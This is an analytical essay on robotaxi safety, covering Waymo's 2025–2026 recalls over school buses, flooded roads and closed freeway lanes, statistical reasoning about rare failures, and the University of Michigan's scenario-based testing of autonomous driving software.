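American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be about to cross the road. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for school buses and then drive on too early. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The rule had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users'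 behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

Waymo installed the release across most of its fleet in mid-September. The first known failure was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed its extended stop arm. Engineers noticed in October that such failures were becoming more frequent, and found the cause. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, and decided on a recall on 2 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

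According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed that its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district reported five more violations in November, though some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving or leaving, and Waymo declined.

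NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote operator in Michigan. The operator answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

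The November update could not have prevented this, because it corrected a rule about blocking other vehicles, and this time a remote operator made the mistake. Waymo's software can reject an operator's advice, but here it followed a wrong answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Austin's schools had documented 19 violations, one while a student was crossing the street, and Atlanta's had recorded six. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, which implies that violations continued for at least three months after the update meant to end them. The lack of citations since then suggests real improvement, although schools close for much of the summer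 and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but kept going. The flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said the defect was that its cars might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping, but it did not explain why. A car that stops on a 40 mph road risks being hit from behind, and the designers may have given that risk too much weight.

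The same day, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. The software's response to deep water did not change, so the protection depended on Waymo knowing in advance where water would collect. When Waymo filed the recall in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy, and NHTSA told it to describe one in an amended report.

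The temporary limits failed within about a month. Il Messaggero reported that two Waymos got stuck on flooded roads in Atlanta in separate incidents after heavy rain, and that the company stopped its service there. It also suspended service in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio before storms forecast for Texas.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with construction zones began in Phoenix. One car drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

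In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the software might fail to recognise the construction zone, might give priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that a passenger whose Waymo drove through a construction zone in May said it sped up despite the signs and flashing lights.

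The June update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones, prioritise them over other hazards, and slow down whenever they might be inside one. Waymo also gave remote operators more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, before all its cars had the update. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who helped write UL 4600, criticised Waymo for acting too slowly. He argued that a company that put safety first would have begun investigating on 11 April and been ready to halt freeway driving before more cars failed. He conceded that Waymo had not disclosed whether it investigated at once. He counted the freeway measures as Waymo's third quick fix to end in more incidents and a recall,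 after those for school buses and floods.

The June update did not solve the problem either. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a later recall filing that lists at least eight entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo made another change on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

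California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, acted after two incidents in particular. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police who were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The police were carrying out a "traffic break", which Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake, which clears the road ahead for a crew to remove debris or deal with a crash. The officers held the Waymo back.

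On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said the construction-zone entry had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", WOKV (2026) reports. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets. It told CBS News that it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it returned to using safety operators there a year after removing them.

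On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. That recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had been obeying an officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

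### Dangerous driving that ends without a crash

A car that passes a stopped school bus hits a child only if a child steps out at that moment and the car fails to brake. Most of the time no child steps out, so the number of injuries is a poor measure of how often cars pass stopped buses.

Waymo received its 12 citations for the bus fault over about seven weeks. Its fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That is about 0.8 citations per million miles, slightly more than the 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's safety record. If one such violation in a thousand led to the car hitting a child, a fleet of that size would hit a child about every twelve years. Waymo found the fault within weeks, which waiting for injuries would not have done, because it monitored how its cars behaved around buses.

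Near misses are therefore useful evidence, but they are hard to convert into an expected number of injuries. The "one in a thousand" above is invented, and the true figure depends partly on the car's speed and whether children are on the pavement. Near misses are also easier to overlook than crashes. Austin's buses had cameras that recorded passing cars, and a district without cameras might have reported nothing.

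Averaging over all driving obscures the danger further. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet drove nearly four million miles a week on the streets covered by its safety figures. At its usual rate, it would have had two or three injury crashes a week. One more crash caused by a school-bus fault would hardly change that rate, and the freeway incidents don't count towards it because Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison.

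Adding cars can also increase the number of dangerous incidents even as the cars improve. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while the crash rate per million miles was falling.

### The same fault in several cars

Waymo's cars share their software, so a row of cones that confuses one is likely to confuse the next. This is probably why seven cars entered closed lanes on a single day in May. A construction crew working behind the cones faces the same danger each time another car arrives, until somebody notices and closes the route to the whole fleet.

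The 13 freeway entries in April and May happened on only three dates, in groups of one, five and seven, whereas RAND's calculation assumes that failures are independent. If each group had a single cause, the variance in the number of entries per period would be about 5.8 times what it would be for independent entries. That multiple is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of entries, (1 + 25 + 49) / 13. Waymo would then need nearly six times as many miles to measure the rate of entries equally precisely, though three dates are too few to estimate the multiple reliably.

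Because Waymo's cars share software, one good update corrects every car within days, while retraining thousands of human drivers would take years. But the August release also spread the school-bus fault to every car, and the fault lasted about two months.

### The long-tail argument

An argument associated with Koopman holds that correcting faults one at a time may make a fleet safer only very slowly. Suppose the software handles 1,000 kinds of situation badly, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. The car would then meet one of these situations every 10,000 miles on average, and a fleet driving four million miles a week would have about 400 such encounters a week.

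If the engineers completely fix one kind of problem, the remaining 999 together occur once every 10,010 miles, so the rate falls by 0.1 per cent. At one fix a week, halving the rate would take nearly ten years. If ten common kinds caused half of the problems, halving it would take ten weeks. The argument therefore depends on the problems being spread thinly over many kinds of situation.

It also depends on how rare each kind is. In the example, a fleet that had driven Waymo's 271 million miles would have met each of the 1,000 kinds about 27 times, so the engineers would have a complete list and would only have to work through it. If there were instead a million kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion miles, cars would still meet one every 10,000 miles. But after 271 million miles the fleet would have met fewer than 3 per cent of the kinds, and nearly every new incident would be unlike any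 before it. We therefore can't tell from the rate of incidents alone how many kinds remain to be discovered.

Progress need not come in steps of 0.1 per cent, because one change can improve a car's response to many kinds of situation at once. Waymo's rule that a car should slow down when it might be in a construction zone applies to every layout of cones, including those nobody has recorded. Machine-learning models can also apply what they learn from one situation to similar ones. But these broader changes may not work, and Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

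The other objection is that most of Waymo's failures don't look like rare, unfamiliar events. School buses and roadworks are common. In San Antonio the software detected the water, and in autumn 2025 the cars stopped for the buses before moving off again. The main difficulty was choosing between two reasonable aims, such as staying put for a bus and getting out of its way. Such conflicts may be rare even when the objects are common, because they depend on where several road users happen to be. More recordings of school buses would help only if they included those arrangements and the engineers had made clear which aim should take priority.

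### Estimating how many surprises will be new

A company can use its own records to judge whether it has seen most of the long tail. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The method applies to any observations sorted into kinds, such as animals sorted into species.

Suppose a company has recorded 200 surprises, meaning situations that its software handled badly, and has sorted them by kind. Some kinds have turned up many times, but 30 of the surprises belong to kinds recorded only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is:

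*N*<sub>1</sub> / *N* = 30 / 200 = 15 per cent

Here *N* is the number of surprises and *N*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds seen exactly once. This works because, if any one of the surprises had come last, it would have been new only if none of the other 199 were of its kind, which is true of 30 of the 200. If the order is random, the last surprise therefore had a 15 per cent chance of being new, and the next one should have almost the same chance. With only 200 records, random variation alone makes any true figure from about 10 to 20 per cent plausible.

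If surprises occur once every 10,000 miles, the estimate implies a new kind about every 67,000 miles. It also implies that a company that perfectly corrected every known kind would remove only 85 per cent of its surprises, because the other 15 per cent are of kinds its engineers have never seen.

In the example with 1,000 kinds, almost none would have appeared exactly once after 271 million miles, so the estimate would be close to zero. With a million kinds, it would be about 97 per cent. The Good-Turing estimate can thus distinguish two fleets with the same rate of surprises.

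The method assumes that past and future surprises come from the same mixture of situations. Waymo changed that mixture when it moved onto freeways, and again when it extended its freeway service to Miami and Austin. A list of surprises compiled on city streets would provide little information about ramp closures. Software updates also change the mixture, because they remove some faults and may introduce others.

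The estimate also requires the surprises to be independent, and the freeway record makes that doubtful. The 13 entries from April and May fall into two kinds. Six cars passed ramp-closure signs and seven drove between cones. Neither kind was seen only once, so the estimate is that no future surprise will be of a new kind. But if all the entries on one date count as a single surprise, there were only three, with ramp closures on two dates and coned lanes on one. Coned lanes were then seen only once, so the estimate rises to one in three. Three observations are far too few to give a useful figure, but counting each car separately clearly made the list look more complete than it was. A car had already met a third kind of surprise in November, when it tried to pass a traffic break.

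How the engineers define a "kind" matters just as much. If they file every incident under "construction zone", no new freeway construction incident will count as a new kind, whereas if they record the exact position of each cone, every incident will. A sensible rule would group incidents that the same fix should prevent, but engineers learn which ones those are only after trying the fix. For example, the school-bus violations of autumn 2025 and January 2026 looked alike to onlookers but had different causes.

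The company must also notice its surprises and record them without bias. A car with nobody aboard may drive through a closed lane without anyone reporting it, and incidents that make the news are more likely to be listed than obscure ones. Even with a complete list, the company could estimate only how often new surprises will occur, not how dangerous they will be. Waymo's high-severity assessment addresses danger by counting only situations that could cause serious injury, but it depends on similar assumptions.

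### "No injuries or collisions"

Waymo replied to the DMV's order that the recent construction-zone encounters on Route 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions". This could be evidence that the cars were still driving safely in a place where they should not have been. A Waymo in a closed lane still has working sensors and can brake for a worker. Waymo argued similarly about school buses in its recall filing, saying that its systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working while its cars passed the buses. Hogan also thought the car in the traffic break would probably have avoided hitting anything, though he supported the suspension.

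The DMV saw the same incidents as a warning. Its order refers to repeated entries into active zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". On this view, the workers had escaped injury by luck, and further entries would eventually hurt someone.

The November recall concerned at least 11 entries into closed lanes, and Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in any of them. This is weak evidence that such entries are safe. By the reasoning RAND applied to failure-free miles, 11 entries without an injury are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with an injury risk anywhere from near zero to 24 per cent per entry. The evidence is weaker still if several cars entered the same closure under the same conditions.

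Other evidence favours the DMV. A car can brake for a worker it detects in time, but at freeway speed it needs a long distance to stop, and workers behind cones do not expect traffic. In its June filing, Waymo described cars driving "at speed" through construction zones and said this made collisions more likely. Its update was meant to slow them down, which would have been unnecessary if they had already been driving cautiously. Waymo's reply covered only Route 101 and did not mention the traffic break on Interstate 280, where the police had to stop the car from getting past.

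Still, the DMV's concern is consistent with Waymo's low injury rate. Eleven entries into closed lanes in about six weeks is nearly 100 a year. If one in a hundred injured somebody, that would add about one injury a year, compared with roughly 135 injury crashes a year on city streets at the fleet's current rate and mileage. The extra risk would be negligible for passengers and other drivers, because it would fall almost entirely on road crews, who gain nothing from the service's good record elsewhere. A regulator has good reason to act on a known danger to those crews before anyone is hurt.

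Waymo's recordings could resolve much of the disagreement now, by showing how fast each car was travelling, how close it came to a worker and when it began to slow down. Waiting for more miles without an injury would be slower. Engineers could also replay each entry in simulation with a worker stepping out at different moments. The DMV has asked for this kind of specific evidence and will not lift the ban until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

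## The University of Michigan's scenario test for autonomous vehicles

California's DMV left it to Waymo to show that its cars can handle construction zones. In October 2026, a group led from the University of Michigan proposed that an independent tester gather such evidence before companies deploy their vehicles on a large scale. The group uses scenario-based testing, in which engineers put a vehicle into chosen situations, such as another car cutting in, instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. Waymo also runs scenario tests, but it tests its own software against targets it does not publish. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's method, and *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

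Six of the nine researchers work at the University of Michigan. The others are at the University of Hong Kong, Tsinghua University in Beijing and Laplace Intelligence in Ann Arbor. Their assessment treats the vehicle as a black box, so a manufacturer would not have to reveal its code. The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving test, with set manoeuvres and a pass or fail for each. In the second, the Driving Intelligence Test, the software drives laps through simulated traffic, and the testers estimate its crash rate.

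### Fourteen manoeuvres

The competency test covers 14 abilities, such as following a car, turning right and stopping for a pedestrian. They correspond to crash types that made up 63.3 per cent of crashes reported in 2021 in Washtenaw County, which includes Ann Arbor. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete.

Each ability has many test cases. Each cut-in case combines a gap between the cars with a difference in their speeds, both measured when the other car starts to move over. The researchers used 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic, to learn how these two values vary and how hard human drivers brake. They then calculated how hard the tested vehicle would have to brake in each case. They left out cases that need braking of less than 0.27 m/s², which are trivial, and those that need more than 7.06 m/s², which is beyond what tyres can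 do on a dry road. They sampled the harder of the remaining cases more densely.

The test has 783 cases, and the vehicle attempts each one three times. If it collides in any attempt, it fails the ability being tested, and failing one ability fails the whole test. A system that avoided a collision in 99.9 per cent of attempts would have only about a 10 per cent chance of completing all 2,349 without one. The pass rule ignores near misses, which the researchers grade separately.

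Nobody can test every gap and speed, so Liu and colleagues assume that a vehicle that passes one case would also pass similar ones. The harder the case, the narrower the range of cases they treat as similar. They add cases until passing them all would give a chosen level of confidence, here 95 per cent. In their cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. Without such an assumption, a vehicle that completed 36 randomly chosen cut-ins without a collision could still collide in up to 8 per cent of cut-ins of that kind.

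### Results for Autoware and Tesla

The researchers tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software designed to drive without a safety operator. They acknowledge that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. Its ODD was city streets with a 30 mph limit, during the day in sunny or cloudy weather. The software passed the tests for six of the 14 abilities.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had published an earlier version of the study under the same title, also with six passes, but not the same six:

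| Situation | Cases in 2026 | Attempts ending in a collision, 2026 | Result in 2025 | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car cutting in | 36 | 0 | Fail | Pass |
| Following a car | 40 | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| Car drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0 | Fail | Pass |
| Oncoming car drifting over | 51 | 71 per cent | Fail | Fail |
| Other car turning left across the path | 99 | 56 per cent | Fail | Fail |
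| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3 per cent | Pass | Fail |
| Other car turning right into the path | 72 | 3 per cent | Fail | Fail |
| Turning right | 37 | 32 per cent | Fail | Fail |
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79 per cent | Fail | Fail |
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | 50 | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 7 per cent | Pass | Fail |
| Other car entering a roundabout | 74 | 46 per cent | Fail | Fail |
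| Stopped car partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| Traffic light | 40 | 0 | Pass | Pass |

Four of the 14 verdicts changed, including the one for the left turn. Autoware passed all 53 left-turn cases in 2025 but collided in 7 of 273 attempts when the researchers used 91 cases. Neither paper explains the difference. The software may have changed between the tests, since both papers describe it only as the latest version. If it didn't change, testing with the smaller set of cases failed to reveal a fault that the larger set revealed, which shouldn't happen if the assumption about similar cases holds.

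Autoware's driving was also uncomfortable in some of the tests it passed. When a car drifted over from the next lane, Autoware never hit it, but the researchers graded its response "aggressive" in 51 per cent of attempts.

Autoware did worst when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, as in the Tempe crash. The researchers bypassed its perception software and gave it the exact position of every road user, so perception errors did not cause this result. In one case from the 2025 version, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, and Autoware braked too late and too weakly. A car travelling at 5 metres per second, the speed the researchers now list for this manoeuvre, can stop in that distance by braking gently, at 0.85 m/s².

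When the test bypasses perception, a failure is more damning because the software had correct information about its surroundings, but a pass is less reassuring because the test doesn't cover perception errors. Uber's software, for example, kept reclassifying the pedestrian in Tempe, and this version of the test would have given it the correct classification.

The researchers included perception in their test of a Tesla Model 3 with an older version of FSD at Mcity, the university's test track. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child into the path of the Tesla, which drove at about 20 mph when nothing was in its way. It passed all ten cases, five with each dummy. The researchers meant only to show that they could test a commercial car, and ten cases are too few to show more. A system that had a collision in a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6 per cent chance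 of passing all ten.

### Making rare dangers common

The competency test cannot produce a crash rate, because the researchers chose its cases for their difficulty and not in proportion to how often they occur. Driving in ordinary simulated traffic would give a rate, but it would take a very long time, for the same reason that RAND's mileage figures are so large. The Driving Intelligence Test therefore uses importance sampling. The testers make dangerous events much more frequent than they are on the road, and then count each resulting crash as only a small fraction of a crash. The estimated probability of a crash is:

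*P* ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *A*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) × *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) / *q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *n* is the number of runs, and *A*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is 1 if run *i* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. *p* is the natural probability of the events in that run, and *q* is their probability in the test.

Suppose somebody runs a red light in front of the vehicle once in 10,000 crossings, and the vehicle crashes in 20 per cent of those cases and in no others. The true rate is 2 crashes per 100,000 crossings, so an ordinary simulation would need about 5 million crossings to produce 100 crashes. The testers instead have somebody run the light in half of all crossings, so 1,000 crossings produce about 500 red-light runners and 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 2 per 100,000, which matches the true rate and takes one five-thousandth as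 many crossings.

The estimate is accurate only if *p* is. If people actually run that light once in 2,000 crossings, the true crash rate is 10 per 100,000, five times the estimate. Simulating more crossings would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error in *p*.

Such an error can also reverse a comparison between two vehicles. Suppose other cars cut in once in 1,000 crossings. Vehicle A crashes in 20 per cent of encounters with red-light runners and 1 per cent of cut-ins, while vehicle B crashes in 5 per cent and 4 per cent respectively.

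| Crashes per 100,000 crossings | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| If people run the light once in 10,000 crossings | 3 | 4.5 |
| If people run the light once in 2,000 crossings | 11 | 6.5 |

A regulator with the wrong frequency would prefer vehicle A, although B would crash far less often on the road.

The Michigan simulator identifies the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash at each moment and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more probable, while all the other vehicles behave normally. According to the 2025 version, the simulator multiplies the natural probability of these manoeuvres by 3,000 but caps the result at 10 per cent at intersections and 1 per cent elsewhere. A manoeuvre with a natural chance of one in a million at a given moment therefore has a chance of three in a thousand in the simulator.

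The simulator chooses these manoeuvres by predicting which ones would lead to a crash, using a model of a human driver in place of the tested vehicle. When it predicts no danger, the traffic behaves naturally. An error that only a machine would make, such as braking for a harmless shadow, therefore occurs no more often than in ordinary simulation.

### The acceleration claim and the crash rate

The claim that such methods save a great deal of testing comes from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a *Nature* paper by several of the same researchers. It reported that their simulated traffic made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They trained the surrounding vehicles by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for the outcomes of its actions. Most moments of driving are uneventful and offer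 little to learn from, so, as Mcity explains, the researchers removed them and trained the vehicles on the dangerous moments that remained. The 2026 papers take their formula for amplifying danger from an earlier article, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues), which found that a few hostile adjustments to natural traffic were enough.

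Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, with six signalised intersections and three roundabouts, in about 936 hours of running time. It crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles, or once every 332 miles. Liu and colleagues put the human rate at 3 crashes per million miles, or one every 333,000 miles, so Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The lap count and crash rate are the same in 2025 and 2026, so the researchers apparently did not repeat the laps.

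Autoware crashed so often that accelerated testing was hardly necessary. An ordinary simulation would produce about 100 crashes in 33,000 miles. At the human crash rate, it would need 33 million miles to produce as many, and only then would the method's reduction in test miles become important. The Autoware result therefore doesn't show how accurate the estimate would be for a vehicle good enough to release.

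The laps also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around an entering car and then stayed stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a fixed set of cases could easily have missed it. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. However, the crash rate in the 2025 version excludes laps on which the vehicle got stuck, even though a car that stops in a roundabout may cause somebody else to crash.

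### When to stop testing

Researchers at Warwick, Gothenburg and City St George's in London have questioned what such tests can prove. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, begin with the number of possible scenarios. Michigan's cut-in cases vary only two quantities. Adding six more, such as the road's curvature and the position of a third car, would give 1.7 million combinations for that one manoeuvre, even if each of the eight quantities had only six settings. The choice of six is arbitrary, because speeds and distances vary continuously.

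Testers cannot test every combination, so they need a rule for when to stop. Zhao and colleagues find no satisfactory rule in current practice. Testers often stop once they have covered a set share of a list of scenarios, but even covering the whole list does not show how often the vehicle will crash. To work that out, they have to multiply the vehicle's failure rate in each type of scenario by how often that type occurs, then add up the results.

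They also dispute the assumption that choosing scenarios cleverly always improves safety more than driving ordinary miles. Suppose testers divide 10,000 tests equally among 100 types of scenario, and the vehicle has one fault, affecting 1 per cent of cases of one type. The 100 tests of that type have a 63 per cent chance of finding the fault. If the type makes up only 0.1 per cent of real driving, 10,000 scenarios drawn at random from real driving would include about ten of that type, and the chance would be 10 per cent. But if it makes up 10 per cent, random testing would include about 1,000 and would almost certainly find the fault. Random testing thus tends to find the faults that would cause failures most often on the road. By contrast, an early study of IBM software cited by Zhao and colleagues found that over 60 per cent of faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only once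 in 5,000 years of use.

Liu and colleagues do have a stopping rule for the competency test, since their confidence formula gives a minimum number of cases, but the formula relies on the doubtful assumption about similar cases. Their crash-rate test is less open to the objection because it weights events by frequency, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, and testers can stop when the random error is small enough. Zhao and colleagues would base the stopping point on how much remaining risk the assessor will accept, which is a decision for a regulator.

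### How realistic the traffic is

A small random error is of little use if the simulated drivers are unrealistic. Drivers in the Michigan simulator crash through inattention, because at each moment they have some chance of failing to notice a neighbouring vehicle for a while. The researchers adjusted these chances until the simulated crashes matched Michigan's records, at 2.93 crashes per million miles compared with 3.00 in reality. The match is not an independent check, because they tuned the simulator to the same five years of crash data. They had no real data to compare for traffic density, speed and waiting times. The crash records also date from before robotaxis were common, so they cannot show how people behave around robotaxis.

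Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator by running the same vehicle on the road and in simulation. In their invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, or 3.4 per cent. The assessor will trust a simulator if there is 95 per cent confidence that its near-miss rate is within two percentage points of the real one. A simulator with 45 near misses in 2,000 scenarios fails, because the confidence is only 83 per cent. An improved version with 58 near misses passes. The assessor then runs 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and gets a near-miss rate of 2.8 per cent, with hardly any random error.

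But the two-point tolerance still applies, and it widens the range for the real rate to between 0.7 and 5 per cent. The 500 real scenarios alone give a range of about 1.8 to 5 per cent, so the 50,000 simulated ones add almost nothing. They would help if the tolerance were much smaller, but establishing a smaller tolerance would take more real driving. For crashes that happen once in several hundred thousand miles, it would take an enormous amount. Simulation therefore reduces the need for real driving most when failures are common enough to check the simulated rate on the road.

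### Situations nobody included

None of Michigan's 14 manoeuvres involves a stopped school bus, a flooded road or a closed freeway lane, the situations in which Waymo's cars repeatedly failed. Simulated traffic can combine programmed elements in ways that no engineer planned, and one such combination revealed the roundabout fault, but it cannot produce a flood unless someone has programmed flooding. The importance-sampling formula gives an event missing from the simulator a probability of zero, so the event adds nothing to the estimated crash rate, however dangerous it is. The Good-Turing estimate cannot fill this gap from simulated driving alone, because the kinds of event that the simulator leaves out never occur in it.

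Liu and colleagues reply that rare events are not the main problem. They cite a study in which over 90 per cent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to test ordinary driving thoroughly, as the Autoware results confirm, but a weaker reason to neglect rare events. Most driving is ordinary, so most crashes would happen in ordinary conditions even if unusual situations were far more dangerous per encounter.

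*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how organisations collect scenarios from recorded traffic, accident reports and expert knowledge in databases such as Safety Pool, StreetWise and ADScene. Each database usually covers one region and has its own format. Two European projects, SUNRISE and SYNERGIES, are connecting them so that a tester can enter an ODD and search them all at once. A strange situation recorded in one country could then be used to test vehicles in another.

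Testers can also get the frequencies that importance sampling needs by having vehicles record everything they meet over many kilometres and counting how often each scenario occurs. To estimate a scenario's risk, they can multiply its frequency by the chance and severity of a crash in simulation. The recording has to be continuous, because a collection of accident reports contains far too many accidents. Even then, the rarest scenarios may appear once or not at all, so their frequencies remain guesses. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of possible scenarios "virtually infinite", and SYNERGIES is still developing ways to measure how much of an ODD a database covers.

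### What a pass would establish

Suppose a vehicle passed all 14 parts of the competency test and had a lower simulated crash rate than human drivers, but the testers bypassed its perception, as they did with Autoware. A regulator could conclude that this version of the software makes sound decisions in common conflicts on city streets in good weather, provided it has accurate positions for everything around it. The regulator could also conclude that the vehicle would crash less often than human drivers in traffic like that in the simulator. Neither finding would establish that it would crash less often on public roads. The researchers can partly address this by testing perception too, because Mcity's equipment can insert virtual cars into the images from a real car's cameras.

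Failing the test justifies a firmer conclusion than passing it. A vehicle that hits most pedestrians who step out away from a crosswalk, even when it has their exact position, is not ready to drive without an operator, and it would be reckless to let it gather driverless miles to confirm this. The test is therefore more useful for keeping bad systems off the road than for certifying good ones. Testers can also repeat all 783 cases and the simulated laps after every software update, whereas a company cannot drive 275 million miles each time.

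The United Nations body that develops international vehicle rules would make such tests one part of a broader assessment. The method that Op den Camp and de Gelder describe includes simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release. The manufacturer combines the results in a safety case, and the authority decides whether to accept it. The standard it should apply is still unsettled. European rules refer to a competent and careful human driver, but nobody has yet turned that description into pass marks for the full range of scenarios.

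## Snow as a test of coverage

The Michigan researchers limited their Autoware tests to sunny and cloudy weather. Waymo first removed its safety operators in Phoenix and Tesla in Austin, both warm places. Their long driverless records therefore include very little snow, although snow is common in winter in many of the cities they might enter next.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the company had driven over 100 million driverless miles but only "tens of thousands" of miles in snow. If that means 20,000 to 90,000, its snow miles equalled 0.02 to 0.09 per cent of its driverless total. Robert Chen, who leads Waymo's product work on weather, gave larger shares in an interview for Hawkins's *Is Waymo ready for winter?* (2025). He said snowy conditions often made up less than 5 per cent of the company's driving data, and the rarer ones a fraction of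 a per cent.

### Winter tests and a September opening

Waymo had already tested in Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and California's Sierra Nevada. In October 2025 it said it would study the different kinds of snow, design for them, validate the result on roads, on test tracks and in simulation, and then open a winter service with guidelines on when the cars may drive. Chen said Waymo's existing system could handle cold and light snow. Engineers built its successor, the sixth generation, for severe winters, with stronger heaters and small wipers for the sensors.

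Waymo began driving in Minneapolis on 20 November 2025 (Waymo, 2025) and in Detroit the same month. In Philadelphia, its software began driving in December with an operator on board. In March 2026, Waymo released videos of its cars on wintry streets in six cities. Hunt (2026) reports that the Philadelphia car was on a freshly ploughed street with a dusting of snow, while those in New York, Denver and Detroit faced harder conditions. The videos show that the cars can drive in snow at least some of the time, but not how often an operator had to take over.

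In Denver, too, the winter miles were supervised. Waymo had hoped to open there early in 2026, and The Colorado Sun reported in autumn 2025 that it was preparing to carry passengers during the winter. The opening was delayed, and Waymo removed the human operators in summer. By late August its new Ojai vans had been carrying employees for more than a month and often drove around empty, according to Chuang (2026), in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*. Waymo called these trips its "final test" in CBS News' *Waymo eyes public launch of robotaxis in Denver*, but the test could not include snow because it took place in July and August.

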